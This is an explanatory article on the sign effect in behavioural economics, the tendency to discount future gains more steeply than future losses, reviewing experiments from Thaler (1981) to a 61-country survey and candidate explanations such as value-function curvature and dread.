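# The sign effect: why future gains are discounted more steeply than future losses

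## What is the sign effect, and how was it found?

The sign effect is the finding that people discount future gains at a higher rate than future losses of equal size and delay. To discount an outcome is to give it less weight because it comes later, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which its present value falls as the delay grows. "Sign" refers to the plus or minus in front of the amount. Many economists call the finding gain-loss asymmetry. It is part of research in economics and psychology on intertemporal choice, which means decisions whose consequences come at different times. *Why wait?* (2026), a mathematical account of when to take a reward or a loss, lists the sign effect among the well-documented facts about how people handle losses.

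Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving $100 now and $150 in a year, so she demands 50% interest to wait. If she owed $100 today and could defer the payment for a year, she would agree to pay at most $110 then, which is only 10% interest. If she discounted the gain and the loss at the same rate, she would agree to pay up to $150.

A person with a low discount rate for losses is less willing to postpone them. Discounting makes a future loss count for less today, so someone who discounts losses steeply will defer them even at a high price, while someone who barely discounts them gains little from deferral and pays now. At a discount rate of zero, a person would not care whether she lost $100 today or next year. At a rate below zero, she would rather lose it today even though waiting would not make the loss any larger, which researchers call negative discounting. *Temporal Discounting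 of Losses* (Hardisty, 2011) illustrates the difference between gains and losses with a small example. Almost everyone offered $5 today or in a year takes it today, but when people must lose $5 today or in a year, some choose the immediate loss and others the later one.

### From an indifference point to a rate

The raw material of all this research is the indifference point, the pair of sooner and later amounts between which a person has no preference. Scholten and Read (2013), in *Time and Outcome Framing in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, set out the usual conversion. If the sooner amount is immediate and the later one comes after t years, the yearly interest rate r is

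r = (later amount / sooner amount)^(1/t) − 1

For $100 and $150 a year apart, the annual discount rate is 1.5 − 1, or 50%. If they were two years apart, it would be √1.5 − 1, or about 22%.

The same answer can be expressed as a rate in other ways. One is the share of the later amount that the delay takes away, which is $50 out of $150, or 33%. Another assumes that interest compounds continuously, so the rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio divided by the number of years, here 41%. For the debt in the example, the rate is 10% under the original convention, 9% as a share of the later amount, and 9.5% with continuous compounding. The choice of convention matters a good deal when comparing percentages across studies, especially for short delays, where the figures run into the hundreds. It cannot reverse the sign effect within a study, because all three measures rise with the ratio of the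 later amount to the sooner one.

### Why one rate should cover both

What made the pattern interesting to economists was the model it contradicted. In the early 1980s, according to *Measuring Time Preferences*, almost all of them accepted a single account of intertemporal choice, the discounted-utility model that Paul Samuelson had proposed in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a long critical review of the field, give its standard form. With c(t) for consumption t years from now, u for the utility it brings at that time and ρ for the discount rate, a person ranks plans by

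U = Σ φ(t) · u(c(t)), where φ(t) = 1 / (1 + ρ)^t

The discount function φ(t) is the share of the value it would have now that an outcome keeps when delayed by t. It depends only on the delay, so the same discount rate has to apply to every outcome, whether it is money won or money lost, large or small, a holiday or a dental bill. Those differences affect only u. Samuelson did not defend this as psychology. As Frederick and colleagues recount, he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, but the model caught on anyway because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

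The shape of the utility function can explain only a tiny part of the gap. The model's single rate applies to utility, while the experiments use dollars. If extra consumption brings less and less utility, a person needs slightly more than plain interest to wait for a gain and will pay slightly less than plain interest to defer a loss. These differences are small because discounted utility treats a windfall or a fine as a change to total consumption, and $100 is a small change to that. Suppose a person consumes $30,000 a year, has logarithmic utility (a common textbook choice) and discounts at 10%. She would want $110.02 in a year in place of $100 now, and would pay at most $109.98 in a year to avoid paying $100 now. That is a gap of four cents, compared with $40 for the woman in the example.

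The textbook analysis of money also implies that gains and losses should be discounted at the same rate. A person with access to a bank should judge any offer of money later against the rate at which she can save or borrow. Scholten and Read describe the benchmark in such experiments as a constant implied rate, equal to the person's opportunity cost of money whether she is receiving or paying.

### Thaler's questionnaire

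In the 1980s researchers began to test the model directly. Utility is difficult to provide directly in a laboratory, so they offered subjects real or hypothetical sums of money at different dates. The economist Richard Thaler published one of the first such studies, *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, in 1981.

His respondents were students, and the money was imaginary. In three versions of the questionnaire, they imagined that they had won a lottery prize, which they could take now or later. They stated how large the later payment would have to be to make waiting as attractive as taking the money now. Each version combined three amounts with three delays, for a total of nine questions. In a fourth version, the students imagined that they had a traffic fine, which they could pay now or later, and stated the most they would pay if they could delay payment by three months, a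 year or three years.

The table gives median answers for gains, taken from Frederick and colleagues and from the online chapter *Exponential discounting anomalies*. The rates assume continuous compounding.

| Delays on the questionnaire | Prize now | Delay | Median amount demanded | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, 1 year, 3 years | $15 | 3 months | $30 | 277% |
| | $15 | 1 year | $60 | 139% |
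| | $15 | 3 years | $100 | 63% |
| | $250 | 1 year | $350 | 34% |
| | $3,000 | 1 year | $4,000 | 29% |
| 1 month, 1 year, 10 years | $15 | 1 month | $20 | 345% |
| | $15 | 1 year | $50 | 120% |
| | $15 | 10 years | $100 | 19% |

The one-year answer for $15 appears twice, as $60 and as $50, because the same question was in two versions of the questionnaire, alongside different delays. Some of that difference may be chance, but it also suggests that the answers don't precisely measure a fixed quantity in the respondent's head.

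Frederick and colleagues report that the implied rates were much lower for fines than for comparable prizes. A student who applied the 139% rate in the second row to a $15 fine would have offered to pay $60 a year later to avoid paying $15 today. Thaler's students offered far less.

The same table shows two other departures from the model. The discount rate falls as the delay grows, and it also falls as the prize grows, which is called the magnitude effect. A fair test for a sign effect therefore holds amount and delay fixed. Comparing a small gain with a large loss, or a one-month gain with a three-year loss, would show a gap in rates even if the sign made no difference.

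Thaler's design also has a weakness, because it presented both the lottery prize and the fine as due now and the later date as a postponement. Scholten and Read describe a robust tendency for people to discount receipts more, and payments less, when they think of a change in timing as a delay rather than as bringing a later date forward (the delay-speedup asymmetry). Both effects would widen the gap between the discount rates for prizes and fines, so some of the gap in the 1981 data may come from the wording.

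Researchers had noticed something odd about losses before Thaler did. Frederick and colleagues list several studies in which a substantial proportion of people chose to take a loss immediately, including two that predate his, by Walter Mischel, Joan Grusec and John Masters in 1969 and by Frank Yates and Royce Watts in 1975. Thaler's contribution was to calculate discount rates for gains and losses in the same way, which showed two different rates where the standard model permits one.

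### Two ways of asking

Thaler used what researchers now call matching, in which the respondent fills in the amount that makes two options equal. For a loss, the questionnaire *How to measure time preferences* asks how large a tax in ten years would have to be to seem as unattractive as paying $300 now. The alternative is to offer a series of choices. For gains, the same questionnaire offers $300 immediately or $250 in ten years, then raises the later amount to $475, $900, $1,750 and so on, and the researcher looks for the amount at which the respondent switches to the later payment.

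A series of choices gives only an interval that contains the indifference point. Someone who takes $300 now over $475 in ten years, but prefers $900 in ten years to $300 now, could have a continuously compounded rate anywhere from 4.6% to 11%. Researchers usually use the midpoint. In a narrower example from Hardisty, a person who picks $10 now over $11 in a year, but $12 in a year over $10 now, is assigned an indifference point of $11.50 and a rate of 14%.

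Matching produced lower discount rates than choice in two experiments cited by Hardisty, in which the same people answered both ways (Ahlbrecht and Weber, 1997; Read and Roelofsma, 2003). One proposed reason is that a person choosing between two offers may look mostly at the delay, while a person filling in a blank has to think about the sizes of the two sums. Another is that respondents may draw inferences from the options listed. If an experimenter offers $900 or $1,750 against $300, they may infer that such sums are reasonable compensation for waiting. In two further studies, people also gave more patient answers when the amounts were listed in descending order than in ascending order.

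Hardisty and colleagues compared the methods in 516 participants, half of whom did the matching task first and half a choice task first. Some imagined that their city would either pay a $300 rebate now or invest the money and pay a different sum in one, ten or fifty years; others faced the corresponding losses. The size and order of the options swayed answers in the choice tasks, but participants found choices easier to understand than filling in blanks, and their choices better predicted consequential behaviour such as smoking. No method is obviously right, and the field has not settled on one. By Hardisty's count from the 2002 review, 52% of studies used choices, 31% matching and 17% something else.

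A discount rate for gains measured with a list of choices is not comparable to a rate for losses measured with a matching question, because the difference in method could itself produce a gap. Evidence for the sign effect therefore has to come from measuring gains and losses with the same method. Across the studies in Hardisty's dissertation, participants discounted losses much less than gains whichever method the researchers used.

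### The 1992 list of anomalies

A decade after Thaler's questionnaire, the sign effect was one of several scattered observations that did not fit discounted utility. In *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* (1992), George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec gave these observations a common form. They followed the example of research on decisions under risk, where the standard theory is expected utility, in which a person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Researchers in that field had built up a well-known list of anomalies, choices that break the theory's axioms, and the list had driven the search for better theories. Loewenstein and Prelec wrote a similar list for intertemporal choice because they thought the lack of one was part of the reason research there had lagged.

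The analogy is closest for what they called the common difference effect. In expected utility, cutting the probabilities of two prizes by the same proportion should not change which gamble a person prefers. In discounted utility, adding the same delay to two dated prizes should not change which prize the person prefers. People violate both rules. For example, someone may break the second by preferring $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. The list also included the magnitude effect, the delay-speedup asymmetry and the sign effect, which they called gain-loss asymmetry.

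Their statement of the sign effect is a good deal more exact than "people discount gains more". Suppose a person is indifferent between gaining a smaller amount now and gaining a larger amount at some later date. Then, faced with losing one of those same two amounts at those same two dates, she prefers to lose the smaller amount now. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2005), in *A Note On The Loewenstein-Prelec Theory Of Intertemporal Choice*, write the condition in symbols. Let v(x) be the value function, which turns a gain or loss into subjective value, and let 0 < x < y. Then

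if v(x) = v(y) · φ(t), it follows that v(−x) > v(−y) · φ(t)

Both sides of the inequality are negative, so the greater side is the less bad option. If x is $100, y is $150 and t is one year, this is the case of the woman from the beginning of this section, who is indifferent between receiving $100 now and $150 next year but would rather pay $100 now than $150 next year.

In this form, the sign effect is a claim about preferences, so one can test it without converting answers into percentages or taking a view on compounding. Amount and delay are the same on both sides, so neither the magnitude effect nor falling rates can produce the result. The condition is quite weak, since it holds both for someone who would pay $149 next year to avoid paying $100 now and for someone who would insist on paying today even if the later bill were smaller. The second person shows negative discounting, an extreme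 case that the sign effect doesn't require. The same discount function φ appears in both lines because Loewenstein and Prelec traced the asymmetry to the value function.

### Anomaly or mistake?

Frederick and colleagues argue that the anomalies of discounted utility differ from those found in research on judgement, which are often errors. For example, many people, told that a woman called Linda was a student activist, say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When someone explains why that is impossible, many of them see the error. People who show the discounting patterns do not think they have made a mistake when a researcher points the pattern out, and Frederick and colleagues suspect that they are right. On this view, the choices are anomalous only relative to a model that was not meant to describe behaviour and that people have no compelling reason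 to follow.

Some evidence on whether people endorse the sign effect comes from an experiment by Frederick and Read. Some respondents valued only delayed gains or only delayed losses, and others valued both. If people thought gains and losses should be discounted at the same rate, those who saw both should have given answers that were closer together. Instead, the gap was slightly larger among them. This suggests that people don't see the difference as a mistake, but respondents who see a gain next to a loss may exaggerate the contrast, and leaving an answer uncorrected is not the same as endorsing it.

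With money, the pattern may also be harmful. The woman who demands 50% on gains and pays 10% on losses might face two decisions on the same day. Offered $100 now or $149 in a year, she takes the $100. Asked to pay $100 now or $111 in a year, she pays the $100. Together, these choices leave her with no net gain. The opposite choices would have left her $38 better off in a year, at no cost today.

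## How well does the finding hold up?

The largest test of the sign effect, published in 2022, covers 13,629 people in 61 countries. It used hypothetical choices with amounts scaled to local incomes, starting from about a tenth of average monthly household income. Americans first chose between receiving $500 now and $550 in a year. If they took the money now, the later amount rose to $600 and then, if they still refused to wait, to $750. If they chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. Participants then chose between paying now and paying later, with the same amounts.

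In this test, a person shows the sign effect if she would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, and would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. The first choice implies a discount rate above 10% for gains and the second a rate below 10% for losses, so no single rate fits both. The team found this pattern in 40.1% of participants, compared with 13.8% for the magnitude effect. In 49 of the countries, the sign effect was the most common of the five anomalies tested. Differences between countries explained at most 8% of the variation in who showed any given anomaly.

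The effect replicated widely, but about 60% of people did not show it. Some of them probably do discount gains more than losses, but by too small a margin to show up in their answers. Someone with a rate of 40% for gains and 25% for losses would give the same answers as someone with a single rate of 30%, because no question tests a rate between 20% and 50%. Random answers can also produce the effect where there is none. Someone who tossed a coin for one gain question and one loss question would show the pattern a quarter of the time, so the 40% should not be compared with zero. The team tried to limit such noise by discarding nearly half of the 25,877 responses, mostly because people had not finished, had rushed or had failed an attention check.

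When prices rise quickly, people have good reason to take money early and pay late, since any fixed sum loses purchasing power. But in countries with severe hyperinflation, participants were extremely impatient for gains without being similarly eager to postpone payments. The sign effect was also the only one of the five anomalies that became more common as inflation rose, though the relationship was weak. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people compare each offer with a market rate of return.

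### Delaying and speeding up

An older objection is that the sign effect comes from the wording of the questions. Thaler asked only about delays, so the delay-speedup asymmetry may have widened the gap he found. Uri Benzion, Amnon Rapoport and Joseph Yagil separated the effect of sign from that of wording in *Discount Rates Inferred from Decisions* (1989) by asking people about both delaying and speeding up gains and losses. Shelley repeated the comparison in *Outcome Signs, Question Frames and Discount Rates* (1993).

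The table gives the mean yearly rates from both, as collected in *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses* (Appelt, Hardisty and Weber, 2011), along with the results of that paper's own two experiments. The rates from those two experiments are much higher, partly because they are simple interest on a three-month delay, so rates are best compared within rows.

| Experiment | Gain, delayed | Gain, sped up | Loss, delayed | Loss, sped up |
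|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzion and colleagues, 1989 | 27% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Shelley, 1993 | 20% | 15% | 11% | 18% |
| Appelt and colleagues, experiment 1 | 129% | 99% | 0% | 58% |
| Experiment 2, default argued for first | 125% | 62% | −4% | 44% |
| Experiment 2, default argued for second | 98% | 90% | 30% | 54% |

In the two older experiments, the wording of the questions matters about as much as the sign. The sign effect is 9 or 10 percentage points when the questions are about delays. It reverses when they are about speeding things up, with losses discounted more than gains by 6 points in the first experiment and 3 in the second. Averaged over both wordings, the sign effect is 2 or 3 points.

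Shelley argued that earlier studies had confounded the sign of the outcome with the frame of the question. She added neutral scenarios, in which neither date is the starting point, and found no evidence of a sign effect in them. Martin Ahlbrecht and Martin Weber reported the same result in 1997. Taken alone, these results would suggest that Thaler's finding was mostly an effect of the word "delay".

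### Measuring utility directly

Abdellaoui, Attema and Bleichrodt (2010) gave the main reply in *Intertemporal Tradeoffs for Gains and Losses*. They used choices between two dated amounts, which is a neutral frame in Shelley's sense, and also dealt with a second possible artefact. Researchers usually calculate discount rates as if twice the money were worth twice as much. If people judge each sum on its own, and extra euros bring less and less utility, this assumption inflates the rate for gains. If utility is closer to a straight line for losses, the rate for losses is distorted less, and a sign effect appears even in someone who discounts both equally.

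Their solution was to measure the utility of money first, in a way that does not require knowing the discount function. Let G be an even chance of €500 and G* an even chance of €2,000, both to be played now. The researchers looked for an amount g₁ that made a person indifferent between

G now plus g₁ in a year, and G* now plus nothing in a year.

In discounted utility, with u(0) set to zero, this means that

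φ(1) · u(g₁) = u(G*) − u(G)

They then looked for a larger amount g₂ that made her indifferent between G now plus g₂ in a year, and G* now plus g₁ in a year. The right-hand side of the equation is the same as before, so the step from g₁ to g₂ must add as much utility as the step from nothing to g₁. The discount function drops out because both steps involve the same one-year delay. After six steps, the researchers had a scale of amounts equally spaced in utility. For the median participant, the gains were €570, €1,020, €1,590, €2,280, €3,030 and €3,780.

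The second stage was to find the immediate amount z that a person considered as good as receiving the top amount on her scale at a later date t. The utility of z divided by the utility of that top amount is φ(t). The same two stages, with the signs reversed, gave the discount function for losses.

The sign effect remained when the analysis allowed for curved utility. The median yearly discount rate was 12.8% for gains and 6.8% for losses at a delay of three months, 8.3% and 5.6% at one year, and 8.0% and 4.6% at four years. The difference was statistically significant at all six delays. Assuming a straight-line utility function would have widened the gap, so curvature accounts for a small part of the effect as researchers usually measure it.

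The experiment has its own weaknesses. All 67 participants were Rotterdam students, and they all answered the questions about gains before those about losses. The interviewer told the few who worried about affording the losses to assume they could get an interest-free loan, which makes paying at once easier than it would be in real life. Still, the 61-country survey also asked people to compare two dated amounts, and it found the sign effect on every continent. Together, the two studies outweigh the null results from the 1990s. Wording can enlarge, shrink or even reverse the effect, but an effect remains when the wording is neutral.

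### Why the wording matters

Appelt and colleagues explain the influence of wording with query theory, a psychological account of how people form preferences on the spot. According to the theory, people think of arguments for one option at a time, beginning with the default, the option they will get if they do nothing. Coming up with those arguments makes it harder to think of arguments for the alternative, so the default ends up with more support.

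This predicts the reversal between gains and losses. When the default is to receive or pay $50 now, arguments for "now" come first. They make a person less willing to wait for a gain, which means a higher discount rate, but they favour paying a loss at once, which means a lower rate.

In their first experiment, 607 American adults each imagined one of four situations involving a gift certificate or a parking fine. In the delay versions, they expected $50 now and could exchange it for a larger amount in three months. In the speed-up versions, they expected $75 in three months and could exchange it for a smaller amount now. They typed out their thoughts before choosing. Participants had more thoughts in favour of acting now, and had them earlier, when "now" was the default. Statistically, these thoughts accounted for the whole effect of the wording on gains and part of its effect on losses.

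Such a correlation could arise if people decided first and made up reasons afterwards, so in the second experiment the researchers told people which option to argue for first. The usual pattern appeared when people began with the default, but when they began with the alternative, the difference between delaying and speeding up was no longer significant for either gains or losses. The sign effect remained, with average discount rates of 94% for gains and 42% for losses. The researchers had excluded 55% of their recruits, more than half of those for failing an attention test, so the 279 people in the sample were unusually careful.

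Query theory thus explains the delay-speedup asymmetry well but does not explain the sign effect. In both experiments, people had more thoughts in favour of acting now when facing a loss, whichever option was the default. Appelt and colleagues suggest that defaults feel stronger when losses are at stake. But a stronger default should have produced more thoughts about paying later when that was the default. If anything, the wording shifted people's thoughts less for losses than for gains.

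### What the averages hide

The average discount rate for a delayed fine in the first of these experiments was 0%, but individual rates had a standard deviation of 75 percentage points. The average may therefore reflect a mixture of people who would pay a good deal extra to postpone a fine and people who would pay extra to get it over with, rather than general indifference about when to pay.

Myerson, Baumann and Green (2017), in *Individual Differences in Delay Discounting*, found that delay affects people's choices about losses in opposite directions. Most people became more likely to put off a payment as the delay grew, but a minority, whom the researchers called debt-averse, became more likely to pay at once. With gains, almost everyone becomes less willing to wait as the delay grows, and people differ only in how much.

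Yeh (2018), in *Individual Differences in Discounting Delayed Gains, Delayed Losses, and Probabilistic Losses*, gives the shares and adds a new sample.

| Sample | Postpone more as the delay grows | Pay at once more as the delay grows | Always pay the smaller amount now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson and colleagues, sample 1 | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Myerson and colleagues, sample 2 | 55% | 23% | 22% |
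| Yeh, 419 people | 57% | 15% | 26% |

Using a different method, Gonçalves and Silva (2015) found three similar groups of about 40%, 40% and 20%. In *Choice patterns reveal qualitative individual differences among discounting of delayed gains*, Yeh, Myerson and colleagues (2020) put the share with negative discounting at about 15%.

These shares may include people whose discount rates are not negative. Every question in Yeh's version was a choice between paying a smaller amount now and a larger amount later, so people who always paid now might have had a negative rate, a rate of zero, or a positive rate of less than about 0.3% a year. They may also have just picked the smaller number each time.

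The debt-averse group raises a different doubt, because its members may have misread the payments as receipts. The questionnaire paired long delays with small increases and short delays with large ones. One question offered a choice between paying $102 now and $105 in nine years, and another between paying $33 now and $90 in four months. People in this group tend to pay at once in the first case and wait in the second, even though waiting almost triples what they owe. Someone who thought they were receiving the money would make the same choices, taking $102 now over $105 in nine years but waiting four months to get $90 instead of $33. Yeh's participants had completed a questionnaire about gains immediately before this one. Yeh argues that their sensible answers about gains make carelessness unlikely, but someone who mistook the payments for receipts would answer both questionnaires as if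 they were about gains, and so would still have answered the first one sensibly.

Some of the people who appear debt-averse probably are. In the study by Myerson and colleagues, debt-averse people scored lower on a measure of impulsiveness and were more willing to wait for larger gains, which suggests a stable trait. A safe reading is that a substantial minority prefer to pay at once when waiting costs little, many of them perhaps because they dread the payment. The share with truly negative discount rates for money is uncertain but probably well below half.

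The same ambiguity affects reports of the opposite result. *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?* (2021) reports that participants discounted future losses much more than future gains. Psychologists commonly treat a preference for the immediate option as impulsive, so they would count someone who chooses to pay now rather than later as a steep discounter. Economists would give her a low discount rate. A finding worded this way can therefore describe the same choices as the sign effect.

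### Choices that mix gains and losses

Most choices in life involve both gains and losses. Exercise takes effort now but improves health later, and borrowing provides money now that must be repaid later. Mansell, Li and Hardisty (2024), in *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices*, tested such combinations with a target sample of 7,000 people, each assigned to one of four conditions. In the gain condition, participants made 17 choices between receiving $100 in three months and receiving an amount from $25 to $105 today. The loss condition used the same amounts, but as money to be paid.

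The mixed conditions shifted every immediate amount by $25. For example, a choice between $50 today and $100 in three months became a choice between receiving $25 today and paying $25 today to receive $100 in three months. The difference between the two options is the same in both versions, so a person who only added up the money would choose the same way.

| Condition | Average patient choices out of 17 | Amount today equivalent to $100 in three months |
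|---|---|---|
| Gain | 10.3 | about $74 |
| Loss now, gain later | 11.3 | about $79 |
| Gain now, loss later | 13.5 | about $90 |
| Loss | 13.7 | about $91 |

A patient choice means waiting for a gain or paying a loss early. The last column converts the average number of patient choices into an indifference point, leaving out the $25 shift. The results fall into two pairs, depending on whether the later outcome was a gain or a loss. Adding an immediate loss to the gain questions made people slightly more patient, while adding an immediate gain to the loss questions made little or no difference. Estle, Green and Myerson (2019), in *When immediate losses are followed by delayed gains*, likewise found that the magnitude effect for a delayed gain persists when an immediate loss comes first.

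This is among the best evidence for the sign effect. The sample is large, neither date is presented as the default, and each participant completed only one of the four versions, so people in the loss condition saw no gain questions. The main weakness is that Mansell and colleagues excluded 22% of people in the loss condition, compared with 10% in the gain condition. In the loss condition, 189 people chose as if they preferred larger losses, apparently because they mistook them for gains, while only four people made the equivalent mistake about gains. This gives some support to the concern about misreading in the debt-averse group.

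Answers about losses were more than noise, however. Impatience correlated with how often people paid their credit card bills late, at 0.28 in the loss condition and 0.23 in the gain condition, a difference that was not statistically significant. But patience over losses was unrelated to the share of income people saved, which patience over gains weakly predicted.

### Imaginary money

Every experiment since 2010 described above used imaginary losses. Researchers have studied losses far less than gains. Mansell and colleagues reviewed 100 papers that compared time preferences with real behaviour, and 93% had measured preferences with gains alone. Tests with real losses are even rarer because, as Appelt and colleagues explain, it is difficult to take money from participants months after an experiment, and ethics boards are reluctant to allow it.

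*A systematic review of delay discounting among workers* (Escobar and Vega Valero, 2026) lists the sign effect among the consistent findings in 16 studies covering 2,826 workers, but only one of the studies tested it, and all 16 used hypothetical outcomes. None of the work discussed here combines the separate experiments on losses into one estimate of the size of the effect. Doing so would be difficult because their average discount rates for losses range from −4% to 58%. The 61-country survey comes closest, by pooling national samples.

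The evidence for trusting hypothetical answers is therefore indirect. Several studies have found no difference between discount rates for real and imaginary gains, although Kris Kirby and Nino Marakovic (1995) found lower rates for imaginary ones. Appelt and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of risky choice, in which people were somewhat more cautious with real money, to a similar degree for gains and losses. If the same holds for choices over time, hypothetical questions might distort both discount rates but leave the gap between them roughly unchanged.

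There is some reason to doubt that the sign effect holds for real money. Anyone can pay an imaginary $500 fine today, but a person with $200 in the bank would have to postpone a real one or borrow. A real creditor may also forget, go bankrupt or settle for less, which makes waiting more attractive. Both considerations would raise the discount rate for real losses and narrow the gap between losses and gains. But people may also doubt that an experimenter will pay them in a year, which would raise the rate for real gains and widen the gap.

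## Why would people discount gains more than losses?

### A value function that bends differently

In Loewenstein and Prelec's explanation, people apply the same discount function to gains and losses but value the amounts differently. They value each gain or loss relative to a reference point, not as a change to total consumption, so the value function v can curve considerably between $100 and $150.

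What matters is the function's elasticity, the percentage change in subjective value for a 1% change in the amount. al-Nowaihi and Dhami write it as

ε(x) = x · v′(x) / v(x)

where v′(x) is the slope of v at x. Loewenstein and Prelec's condition for the sign effect is that if v(x) = v(y) · φ(t), with y larger than x, then v(−x) > v(−y) · φ(t). Dividing the equation by v(y), and the inequality by v(−y), which is negative and so reverses it, gives

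v(−x) / v(−y) < φ(t) = v(x) / v(y)

Moving from x to y therefore increases the subjective size of a loss by a larger proportion than that of a gain. For this to hold for all such pairs, v must be more elastic for losses than for gains.

Power functions give a simple example because their elasticity is the exponent. Let φ(1) = 0.9, and let v(x) = x^0.5 for gains and v(−x) = −λ · x^0.9 for losses, where λ is a multiplier for loss aversion. The gain y in a year that matches a gain of $100 today solves 100^0.5 = 0.9 · y^0.5, which gives $123 and a discount rate of about 23%. The matching loss solves λ · 100^0.9 = 0.9 · λ · y^0.9, which gives $112 and a rate of about 12%.

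The multiplier λ is on both sides of the second equation, so it cancels. Someone who feels losses ten times as strongly as gains has the same 12% discount rate for losses as someone who feels them equally. Loss aversion alone therefore cannot produce the sign effect in this model. If the two exponents were equal, the two rates would be equal too. Loss aversion matters only when a choice involves weighing a gain against a loss.

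*Sign-dependence in intertemporal choice* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and l'Haridon, 2013) estimated the whole model from 65 Rotterdam students' answers to questions about hypothetical sums of up to €500. Subjective value was roughly proportional to the amount for gains, but doubling a loss slightly more than doubled its subjective size. Value was therefore more elastic for losses, as Loewenstein and Prelec had assumed. The loss-aversion multiplier was a modest 1.31.

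The difference in elasticity was not enough to explain the sign effect. When the researchers allowed gains and losses to have separate discount functions, the model fitted much better (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 259.1, p < 0.001). Its estimates imply that, after accounting for curvature, a gain five years away keeps 56% of its value and a loss keeps 71%. The gap came mostly from long delays. The median student valued gains and losses identically at one year, for both €200 and €300, but treated €500 in five years as equivalent to about €297 now if it was a gain and €391 if it was a loss. The 2010 experiment that measured utility directly had also found a sign effect that remained after accounting for curvature.

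### The trouble with small losses

In the power-function example, a higher exponent meant a lower discount rate. Loewenstein and Prelec used the same logic to explain the magnitude effect by assuming that the value function v becomes more elastic as amounts grow. They assumed this for losses too, which implies that people discount large losses less than small ones.

Hardisty, Kirstin Appelt and Elke Weber found the opposite. They asked people to imagine a tax error of $10 or $10,000, either in their favour or against them, which they could settle now or for a different amount in a year. The table shows average results for the 199 people in the analysis.

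| Tax error | Yearly discount rate | Equivalent amount in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of $10 | 51% | $16.60 |
| Gain of $10,000 | 29% | $13,310 |
| Loss of $10 | −6% | $9.42 |
| Loss of $10,000 | 7% | $10,740 |

The magnitude effect, in which people discount small amounts more steeply than large ones, appears for gains and reverses for losses. Several earlier studies found no magnitude effect for losses, but they always offered a choice between a smaller immediate loss and a larger later one, so they could not have detected a discount rate of zero or below. In this experiment, 78% of people facing the $10 loss had a discount rate of zero or below, compared with 23% of those facing the $10,000 loss.

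A value function whose elasticity fell as losses grew could reproduce the reversal, but no value function can produce a negative discount rate. As long as φ(t) is below one, a loss of $10 next year is less bad than a loss of $10 today, whatever the shape of v. The model therefore cannot account for people who would rather pay the same amount now than later.

It also needs a lot of curvature to explain the results for $10,000. With power functions, those two rates require v to be about four times as elastic for losses as for gains. If a loss twice as large felt twice as bad, a gain would have to be 16 times as large to feel twice as good. Abdellaoui and colleagues found nothing close to this, although they used much smaller sums.

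Hardisty, Appelt and Weber propose that people want to settle both gains and losses immediately, and that this wish is worth roughly the same sum to them whatever the amount at stake. It would make people less willing to wait for a gain or put off a loss, especially when the amount is small. Participants wrote down their thoughts before choosing and classified them afterwards. Wanting the matter settled made up a smaller share of thoughts when the amount was $10,000, and such thoughts statistically accounted for part of the effect of magnitude.

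But a wish worth a few dollars can hardly affect a choice about $10,000, where the gap between gains and losses was still 22 percentage points. Something that grows with the amount must explain most of that gap.

### Dread and savouring

One possible explanation is the experience of waiting. In *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, Loewenstein (1987) asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay now to obtain or avoid various events at different delays. On average, they would pay more for a kiss from a film star of their choice in three days than for an immediate one. They would also pay slightly more to avoid an electric shock in three days than an immediate one, and substantially more to avoid a shock in one or ten years.

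In another survey, he asked people for the lowest wage, paid immediately, that they would accept for three unpleasant hours of cleaning hamster cages. The average was $30 if the work was in the coming week and $37 if it was a year away. Only 2 of the 37 respondents asked for less when the work was further off. Dread would explain this, but so would people expecting their time to be more valuable in a year.

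Loewenstein added the pleasure and pain of anticipation to the discounted-utility model, and both grow stronger as the event approaches. His model explains why people may put off the dentist as long as they can, then ask for the first available appointment when a reminder arrives. A long delay reduces both the pain and the dread, while a short one mostly adds dread. The model also implies that people will get brief, vivid events over with but postpone lasting harms (his example is losing a leg), because a lasting harm outweighs the dread beforehand.

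*Why wait?* has a simpler model of dread. Let γ be the ordinary discount rate, and suppose that waiting for a loss of size L costs κL in dread per unit of time. The present weight of a loss at delay τ is then the discounted loss plus all the discounted dread before it:

L · e^(−γτ) + L · (κ/γ) · (1 − e^(−γτ)) = L · [κ/γ + (1 − κ/γ) · e^(−γτ)]

With γ = 0.10 a year, κ = 0.06 and a delay of ten years, the loss itself keeps 37% of its weight and the dread adds 38%, for a total of 75%. An observer who ignored dread would infer a discount rate of about 3% instead of 10%. If κ exceeds γ, waiting increases the total. At κ = 0.12, the same delayed loss weighs 113% as much as an immediate one, so it is better to take it now. Dread can thus explain negative discounting, which the value function cannot.

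The model makes two assumptions that are hard to believe. The first is that dread is as strong ten years before the event as on the day before, so with κ = 0.06 even a loss centuries away would keep 60% of its weight. The second is that dread is proportional to the loss, which implies the same discount rate for $10 as for $10,000. To match Hardisty's results, dread would have to grow more slowly than the loss.

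For there to be a sign effect, dread must also be stronger than savouring. Savouring makes it easier to wait for a gain, and dread makes it harder to wait for a loss, so both lower the discount rate an observer would infer. If they were equally strong, they would lower the rates for gains and losses by the same amount, and there would be no sign effect. If savouring were worth only 0.02 a year in the example, a gain ten years away would keep 49% of its value while the loss kept 75%.

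### Is dread stronger than savouring?

In *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, Hardisty and Weber (2020) conclude from three main studies and twelve supplementary ones that the sign effect comes from how people feel while they wait. They argue that people enjoy imagining a future gain but dislike waiting for it, so the two feelings partly cancel. With a future loss, people dislike both the imagining and the waiting.

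In an earlier study in Hardisty's dissertation, 169 people rated the anticipation of ten good and ten bad events on a scale from −100 to 100. Anticipation averaged 18 for the good events and −45 for the bad ones, although people expected the good events to be slightly more intense when they happened. Anticipating a $50 cheque scored 13, and a $50 fine −27. For all 20 events, people who found the wait more pleasant were more inclined to postpone the event.

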